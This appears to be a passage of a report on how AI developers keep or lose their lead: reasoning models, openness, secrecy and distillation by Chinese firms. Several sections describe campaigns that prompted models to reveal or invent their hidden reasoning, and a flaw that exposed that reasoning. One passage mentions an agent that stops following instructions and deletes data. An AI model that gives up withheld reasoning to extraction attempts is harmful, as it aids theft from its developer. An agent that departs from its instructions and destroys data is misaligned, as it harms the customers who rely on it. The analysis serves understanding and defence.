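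Price is another clue. If the same server costs $30 an hour to run and customers pay $10 per million tokens, it has to produce about 830 tokens a second across all customers to break even. A rival whose own server produces half as many knows that the developer has found a more efficient method or is selling at a loss. The two calculations don't reveal a design, but they can help a rival avoid pursuing the wrong one.

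### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing before it answers, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. On AIME, a US exam for the best high school mathematicians, the full o1 model averaged 74%, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also published several complete reasoning traces and described how the model corrects its own mistakes, breaks hard steps into easier ones and drops an approach that isn't working.

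OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training questions or the amount of computing power behind o1. Customers saw only a summary of each reasoning trace. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor traces that it had not trained to please users, and did not want to show such text to the public. It also cited "competitive advantage", which the programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean keeping other companies from training on the traces.

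A developer that matches a rival's released model may still be well behind the rival's unreleased work. By late November, people were discussing a DeepSeek model that reportedly matched o1-preview. In the comments on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024), one reader warned that o1-preview was already far behind the full o1. OpenAI's own figures support the warning. On the day o1-preview was released, it scored 45% on AIME, while the full o1, which customers could not yet use, scored 74%.

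DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that explained the training in some detail. The simplest version, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek's ordinary language model V3 and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. It wrote a group of answers to each question. A program then gave each answer a reward, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running a piece of code against tests. An algorithm called GRPO turned the rewards into scores:

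score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at each step. When all four answers are right, or all are wrong, they contribute nothing to training. Comparing answers within the group saves a lot of computing power because other common algorithms need a second model, typically as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer ought to be.

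After thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME had risen from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to o1's score in September. Its answers had also grown longer, and it had begun to recheck earlier steps in its reasoning. But the answers mixed languages and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 more examples, retrained V3 on those, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above the December version of o1.

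DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed. One rewarded the model for each step of its reasoning instead of for its final answer. The other searched through a tree of possible steps, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did with moves in Go. Both were plausible guesses at how o1 worked, so the paper probably saved other teams months of effort.

DeepSeek's ingredients came from several places:

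| Ingredient | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The news that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works | OpenAI's announcement |
| The news that more training and more thinking time keep helping | OpenAI's announcement |
| Examples of good reasoning | OpenAI printed a few, but DeepSeek reports using none for R1-Zero |
| The GRPO algorithm | A paper that DeepSeek researchers published in early 2024 |
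| A strong model to start from | DeepSeek's own V3 |
| The choice to reward final answers and not single steps | DeepSeek's experiments, according to its paper |
| The training questions | Not public |

OpenAI's release of o1 therefore seems to have given other developers direction and confidence more than a technique. *DeepSeek-R1* credits o1 as the first model to improve by reasoning at greater length, and adds that none of the published research on rewards and search had produced comparable results. But DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning to train models in mathematics for months before o1 appeared, so it might well have developed a similar model without the hint, only later. In the same month as R1, Moonshot AI presented a reasoning model that also matched o1 without tree search. The two companies reached similar, fairly simple recipes within days of each other, four months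 after a public demonstration, which looks like the "four minute mile" effect, although a leak that reached both companies would look the same from outside.

The timing suggests how much OpenAI gained by waiting. It made early progress in November 2023 but released nothing from that work for ten months, and DeepSeek's R1 followed only four months after the release. This is a single case, and the lack of a strong enough starting model may have held DeepSeek back more than the lack of an idea, since it finished V3 only in December 2024.

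Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether DeepSeek found the same method, because OpenAI has never published its own. DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, but it revealed more in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. DeepSeek also told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, as people at OpenAI reportedly suspected. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule this out but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed the recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

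DeepSeek's release helped far more people than OpenAI's had. To use OpenAI's hint, a company needed a research team that could work out the method for itself, but a much weaker team could follow DeepSeek's instructions. DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. By September 2025 R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times, and Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that it might have inspired, in some way, almost all that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

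### What a developer gains by being open

DeepSeek could have kept the method secret and sold access to the model, as OpenAI did. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom mainly examined whether openness is good for the world, but he also listed several benefits to the developer that could explain why a company would choose it. He defined openness as publishing ideas and source code as soon as practicable.

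Publishing helps companies recruit, because researchers want to build a reputation, and the most talented young ones gain the most from showing what they can do. It also brings the company prestige and lets managers compare their research with outside standards. It can also bring in revenue if the company owns something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads. Bostrom's example is a software firm that gives away its program and sells technical support. Alibaba, which rents out computing power, can also earn money when people run its free models. Because copying takes time, the inventor of a published idea still has a short period to profit from it alone.

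Outsiders may also improve the work a developer shares. Bostrom thought this would especially help safety work, because a developer can more easily fool itself about how safe its AI is than about how capable it is. Tests show how capable an AI is, but a hidden danger may not appear until later.

The drawback of disclosure is a smaller lead. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Bostrom worried about this mostly because a leader in a close race can't pause without losing its lead. He imagined that making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the AI is otherwise finished. In the example with invented rates, a leader is 3.6 months ahead if it keeps disclosing and 7.2 months ahead if it doesn't, so only a leader that stopped disclosing could finish the extra work before being overtaken.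 A leader would face the same problem if its safety method made the AI much slower.

Bostrom thought openness also had an important benefit, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolize advanced AI. He still leaned toward thinking that a tighter race would raise the long-term risk to humanity, though he called his analysis preliminary.

He also pointed out that a developer could start open and close later. Ideas published long before the critical period would have spread by then anyway. In the example, leaks and spying together let secrets out at a rate of 0.5 a year, so only about 8% of today's secrets would still be secret in five years, and publishing them now would reduce the developer's lead at that point only slightly. But if the developer can end openness whenever it likes, other people have no reason to trust it as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

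A follower loses less by publishing than a leader does, a point that Bostrom's analysis doesn't develop. The companies ahead of it already know most of what it could publish, while a free model attracts users and staff and makes it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. This fits the fact that Meta and several Chinese companies have released the weights of their best models while OpenAI and Anthropic have not. If this is the main reason followers release their models, one that catches up should become less open.

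### How far developers have closed

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of texts in its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing competition and safety. In 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, but they were weaker than the models it was selling.

Google published the transformer in 2017 but has since become much more cautious about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had made approval harder to get. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher who could not imagine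 the company releasing the transformer papers for general use now.

A six-month embargo is a fairly mild form of secrecy. If leaks and spying expose an idea at a rate of 0.5 a year, an embargoed idea stays secret for 5.3 months on average, compared with two years if the company never publishes it. A developer that finds 30% of its new ideas itself therefore gains 1.6 months of lead from the embargo, compared with 7.2 months from never publishing. The harder approval process may matter more, since it will keep some papers from ever coming out.

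DeepMind may have lost staff because of its secrecy, which would fit Bostrom's point about recruitment. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that the data company Zeki found that DeepMind's position in the market for researchers worsened as DeepMind tightened its publication rules. But of the people who left in the year before the report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. None of these companies publishes much about how it trains its best models, so most of the people who left DeepMind are unlikely to have done so to publish more freely.

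*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI companies on openness. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. The drop overstates the change in openness because the 2025 edition added harder questions and new companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its report for Gemini 2.5.

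Anthropic rose from fifth to second among the six, though it releases neither its weights nor its training methods. Companies also earn credit on the index for publishing tests of a model's risks and information about its use. Bostrom likewise distinguished openness about safety and goals from openness about algorithms, and a developer can be quite open about its safety work and goals without helping competitors much.

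Meta has been moving away from openness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been the most prominent American advocate of open models, but wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it released.

Some Chinese developers have become more closed and others more open. Alibaba still releases the weights of many Qwen models, but it withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it came out in September 2025, and sold access to it. Baidu had long argued for closed models but released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025. Moonshot AI withheld the weights of its first reasoning model but released those of a later and much larger model, Kimi K2. Of the three, only Alibaba offers some support for the prediction that followers become more closed as they catch up.

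The Chinese government may end up deciding whether Chinese companies keep releasing open models. President Xi Jinping committed China to open source in a 2026 speech in Shanghai, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *Kimi and Xi*, ChinaTalk's staff debated whether that commitment would last once a Chinese model became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Their scenarios ranged from letting companies release what they like to full nationalization. One scenario in between was a Chinese version of Glasswing, the program in which Anthropic let selected organizations use Mythos to find security flaws.

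### Models that few people can use

Some developers now withhold access to a model as well as its weights. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users while the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first in the world.

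Restrictions meant to prevent misuse, like Anthropic's on Mythos, do little to protect a lead, because a competitor can still put almost any ordinary question to Fable and study the answers. A model that stays inside the company is much harder to learn from. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof. Competitors learned that such a model existed and roughly what it could do, much as they had from o1, but they couldn't buy access to it, time its answers or see its price.

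### Can a leader afford to stop selling?

A developer would reveal the least by selling nothing. Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could live on outside money for about five years, citing DeepMind, which by 2019 had never made a profit and was costing Google's parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

Anthropic's accounts show how much more a leading developer spends today. It had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to the securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so it spent about $17.6 billion on its operations in three months. At that pace, it would spend about $350 billion in five years, which is in the same range as the cost of the Apollo moon program in today's money.

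A company without customers would not have to pay for the chips that serve them. If those chips account for half the cost, which is only a guess, it would need about $175 billion, or $35 billion a year, still 35 times what DeepMind was losing. Its spending would also have to grow to keep up with competitors. The filing lists about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can hardly meet these commitments unless its sales grow a great deal or investors provide more than any private company has ever raised.

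One conclusion is that Kokotajlo's claim no longer holds for an independent company. Such a leader has to sell something close to its best model, because customers can switch to a competitor. This supports Christiano's view that a project that refuses to sell will fall behind in computing power. The exceptions are a developer with a very rich parent, such as Google DeepMind, and one with a government behind it. The United States could probably fund a leading developer that had no sales, since it paid for Apollo.

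The same accounts also support the opposite conclusion, that a leader can pay for its secrecy out of its sales. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, and its revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third. None of its customers gets the weights or the training methods. A developer in this position doesn't need patient investors to keep secrets. It can also sell one model while temporarily keeping a better one to itself, as OpenAI did during the ten months before o1. On this reading, Kokotajlo was wrong about where the money would come from but right that a leader could afford to keep its advances to itself.

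The second conclusion better fits the behavior of the leading American developers, which have been publishing less while selling far more. But it holds only to the extent that customers can't infer the know-how behind a model from its answers, and a rival can buy millions of those answers.

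## Distillation: training a rival model on a product's answers

In distillation, a weaker "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Much distillation is uncontroversial. Toner told the Senate that Google distills its larger Gemini models into the fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, and that academics often distill commercial models for research. Companies object when a competitor distills their models.

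### From a list of tasks to a trained student

Suppose a developer wants its model to write better software. The developer gathers 100,000 programming problems and sends each one to the teacher four times, for 400,000 answers in total. It runs the answers against tests and throws out the failures and near-duplicates. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers, perhaps 250,000 of them, one word at a time, as it would with any other text. The student gradually becomes more likely to solve new problems the way the teacher does.

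The choice of tasks largely determines what the student learns. It learns little from problems it can already solve, and training on a narrow set of tasks makes it good at only those tasks. Filtering the teacher's answers matters because the student copies mistakes as readily as good work.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google developed the original method in 2015, for models that recognize images and speech. Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. If the teacher gives answer i a score of zᵢ, its probability is

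pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature, and raising it makes unlikely answers count for more. The student computes its own probabilities qᵢ in the same way, and training adjusts it to reduce

loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the teacher, a language model, continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat" at 60%, "sofa" at 30% and "floor" at 10%. At a temperature of 2, these become about 47%, 33% and 19%. The student learns from this single example that "sofa" is a good alternative and "floor" a possible one.

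*Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, explains that a rival that buys answers usually gets only the text. It sees that the teacher wrote "sofa" and trains its student to make that word more likely, with a loss of −log q, where q is the probability the student gives "sofa". Averaged over many answers, this equals the original loss at a temperature of 1, because "sofa" turns up 30% of the time. Text therefore eventually conveys the same preferences, but the rival needs many more examples. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text, though most of the industry now uses it for both methods.

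Developers also use the teacher, the stronger model, to clean their training data and grade the student model's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable model can judge whether the student has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking anything. The grades can then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the student improves through its own attempts instead of by imitating the teacher.

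### What the student learns

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several smaller models and published the results. Epoch AI compares R1 with four of these models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen models. MATH, like AIME, consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
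|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second largest | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third largest | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to R1 in mathematics, although R1 has about twenty times as many parameters (671 billion in total). The smallest does well on the easier mathematics problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can apparently learn a routine for solving problems much more easily than it can store a large body of scientific knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's whole range of abilities.

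Good results on a few tests can also overstate what a student model has learned, since its developer may have chosen training tasks that resemble the tests. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on questions that depend on recalling facts.

Distillation doesn't give the rival the teacher model's weights, and the rival learns almost nothing from the answers about how the teacher was trained. Toner says distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, mainly the production of training data, but cannot be used to steal a whole model. The rival still needs a strong model to start from and chips to train it. According to Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Epoch AI cites, it probably also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model that works through long tasks has to learn from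 its own trial and error.

Distillation therefore reduces a leading developer's advantage in capability more than its advantage in ideas. A student model may write code nearly as well as its teacher even if the student's developer does not know which technique made the teacher good at it. To improve on the teacher, that developer has to discover the technique or find a different one.

A rival that depends on distillation also can't start until the teacher model is released. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and the rival takes a month to collect answers and two to train on them. The rival then has a comparable model in July at the earliest, six months after the leader. If the leader had delayed the release until July, the gap would have been nine months.

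### Why reasoning traces are worth more

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a student model that sees only the answer learns almost nothing about how to solve the next problem. A reasoning trace may be thousands of words long and show which approach the teacher model tried first, why it abandoned it and how it caught an error. The security company Xint argues that these abandoned approaches and corrections make raw reasoning much richer training data than final answers (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

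OpenAI used coding and defensive security tasks to compare student models trained on exact reasoning traces with those trained on summaries. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the students trained on exact traces did better, even after both groups had a little reinforcement learning. The result supports OpenAI's own policy of showing customers only summaries, but it is also unsurprising, since a summary leaves out most of the steps.

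Some rivals try to get around the summaries. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible explanation that may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but a student model can still learn from it.

Others have tried to obtain the hidden text itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, 2026, describes an operation that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI withholds, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot AI were behind part of the operation but offered no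 hard evidence.

If OpenAI's account is right, the extraction was espionage, not just misuse of a voluntary disclosure. By OpenAI's dates, it had just begun when Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of such extraction.

### The companies' accusations

American officials suspected distillation as soon as R1 came out. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its model with knowledge distilled from OpenAI's models (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). He did not make that evidence public.

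In February 2026 OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and was disguising its methods, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The same month, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its models' reasoning, but it did not name the company responsible.

Anthropic gave the most detail. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Dividing that total in proportion to each company's exchanges gives:

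| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies acceptable to Chinese censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | Multi-step tasks, use of software tools, coding, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 120 to 325 billion | Coding and use of software tools |

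CNAS argues that these quantities, even when split among the three companies, are far larger than the set of worked examples used to train R1, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens. That is true of the shares taken by MiniMax and Moonshot AI. But DeepSeek, the company most closely associated with distillation in public debate, took less than one percent of the exchanges, and its estimated share is smaller than the R1 set. DeepSeek may have collected more from other American companies, or from Anthropic without being caught.

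Anthropic's evidence about who was responsible is fairly good. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and details of the requests in another campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China.

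Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of ordinary customers. CNAS found that the busiest Chinese reseller of Claude access had made over 50,000 sales, and that another listed the cost of banned accounts among its normal expenses.

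The reported scale of distillation grew during 2026. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known operation against it, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies. At the peak, operators sent nearly 3 million requests a day from some 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case it investigated involved a model from the company's most capable class, Fable or Mythos.

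### The advisory from three US agencies

On September 8, 2026, the US government made a much broader accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

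The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but the dates in DeepSeek's entry conflict with the release dates of its models. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Alleged source for V3 and R1 | Released | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
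| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | OpenAI has sold no models under these exact names | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

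Eight of the twelve listed models came out after R1, so they cannot have helped train its original version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly used it. The agencies most likely counted later updates to DeepSeek's models under the same names. DeepSeek released new versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, and some of the listed models came out early enough to have contributed to them.

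The list also leaves out OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 matched. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o wrote long reasoning traces, so the advisory doesn't support the suspicion that the original R1 learned to reason by copying o1. But it doesn't exonerate DeepSeek, because answers from GPT-4o could have improved V3 in other ways.

Other entries have smaller problems. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose license permits almost any use. These mistakes are a reason to doubt what the advisory says about which models were used to train which others. They cast less doubt on the general claim that the companies distill American models on a large scale, which Anthropic's account records support separately.

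The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Buying Claude's answers would have added little to it. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would have cost less than $40,000, even at the top estimate. The large saving was in research and computing that DeepSeek did not have to pay for, and nobody has reliably estimated it.

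### Replies from China

Chinese commentators have mostly answered that distillation is normal and the accusations are political. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper when the article appeared.

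Tian is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of service. DeepSeek's denial to Nature's reviewers the year before was more specific, but it covered only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In September 2026, the Chinese government replied by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

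### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development. CNAS reasons similarly that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into something that didn't help them. It adds that China has few firms selling expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get such data elsewhere. It also quotes a Fudan University researcher urging Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts".

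These are good reasons to think distillation helps, but weak evidence that it helps more than anything else. At $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's exchanges would cost about $3 million even at the top estimate. That is far less than training a leading model costs, so a company would pay it for even a modest improvement.

Toner reached a different conclusion in April 2026. She thought the evidence of distillation was strong, but that public information did not show how much distillation mattered. She judged several other factors to be at least as important to the Chinese companies' ability to follow quickly, including the skill of their own scientists and the theft of other secrets. She spoke before Anthropic reported the much larger Alibaba operation and before the agencies published their advisory. The agencies may also have secret intelligence that supports their view, though the advisory's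 confused dates are a reason for caution.

Epoch AI asked how a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could keep up, which was roughly the position of several Chinese companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A poorer developer might have better ideas, but the richest companies can afford more experiments and usually pay researchers more. Copying published or leaked techniques helps a follower less than it might seem, because the leaders can copy them too. Distillation mostly helps the follower, since a leader gains little by training on a weaker model's answers.

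Epoch AI weakly estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Its evidence is mixed:

- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the apparent saving was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, so the answer depends heavily on the test.
- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most that saving.
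- OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

The estimated fourfold saving would turn a tenfold disadvantage in computing power into a 2.5-fold one. Epoch AI considers distillation the best of the three explanations for how poorer developers keep up, though it still thinks computing power matters most. Its figure is an estimate of how much distillation could help a follower, not of how much any Chinese company has gained from it.

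A proper test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't settle the matter either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as coding and science and lag more on abstract puzzles, but that could be because the companies distilled coding skills or because they put their own effort into the skills customers pay for.

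Epoch AI's middle position looks the most plausible. Distillation probably explains a good part of how some Chinese companies keep up in coding and multi-step tasks, where Anthropic saw most of the traffic. It explains the original R1 much less well, since other researchers have tried R1's published method with good results. The benefits also spread to other companies. If a company that distills an American model releases its student model's weights, competitors can train on the student's answers without contacting an American company, and by then banning the first company's accounts would not stop them.

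### Hiding the reasoning

Developers' first defense is to withhold the most useful training material, which is the model's full reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally show customers a summary of it at most. This defense fails if someone can extract the full text from the model, as several people did in 2026.

In August, researchers showed that they could recover hidden reasoning from all three companies' models. OpenAI added protections, but they did not cover a feature that compresses long conversations so that a model can continue them. That month, Xint discovered that this feature could also expose the reasoning. According to Mascellino, OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 23 and paid Xint $6,000, and Xint published its findings three days later. Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered, so its work does not show how much a student model would have gained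 from it.

By November, O'Shei writes, OpenAI had reported that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in its own tests. If those rates held, a rival that wanted 800,000 traces, the number of examples DeepSeek used to retrain V3 for R1, would need about 1.5 million attempts against the older model and 400 million against the newer one. The 400 million attempts would be well over twice the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in three months. The calculation assumes that the rival uses only methods OpenAI thought to test, but someone could quickly find another, as Xint did soon after an earlier round of fixes.

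Hiding a model's reasoning has a downside for honest customers. O'Shei, a programmer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions. A customer who sees only a summary may not notice the problem until the agent has deleted something important.

### Finding the distillers

A request for data analysis that looks innocent on its own becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for such patterns. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for students, startups and security researchers, which distillers had often abused.

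Because distillers are rare among customers, even a good detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. If the developer bans them all, eleven of every twelve bans will fall on innocent customers. If it investigates each case first, the distillers have more time to collect answers. Toner warned of this trade-off and thought some defenses could make American companies less competitive.

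A developer can give a suspected distiller answers that are worse to learn from, instead of banning it. The three agencies recommend making subtle changes to the answers suspects receive. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways of rewriting a reasoning trace so that it trains a student badly, or so that it carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that could later help show where a student's training data came from. Distillers may notice the changes, and the agencies say Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to spot such countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) describes altered traces designed with the risk of detection in mind. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller may be worse off than one who gets banned, since she doesn't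 know that anything is wrong.

Sharing warnings does less harm to customers. Distillers spread their requests across several companies and cloud services, so each sees only a fragment. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to show it to Anthropic. CNAS proposes that companies exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, which would reveal a match without disclosing the text. Lawyers are unsure whether American competition and privacy laws allow this, which slows companies down. When CNAS wrote in June 2026, xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group through which other developers had begun to share information.

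None of these measures would do much against a rival that buys records of other people's conversations with the model. Martindale calls this route elusive. The questions came from ordinary customers, so the developer has no unusual traffic to detect, and the rival never needs an account. But the rival can't choose the questions, which makes the data less suited to teaching a particular skill. To close this route as well, a developer has to keep its best model from the general public and give up the income from selling it.

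## How far behind the followers are, and what the gap shows

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to ten months, whatever mix of papers, leaks, spying, distillation and original research the followers rely on. The range is wide because researchers measure the gap in different ways.

### How researchers measure the gap

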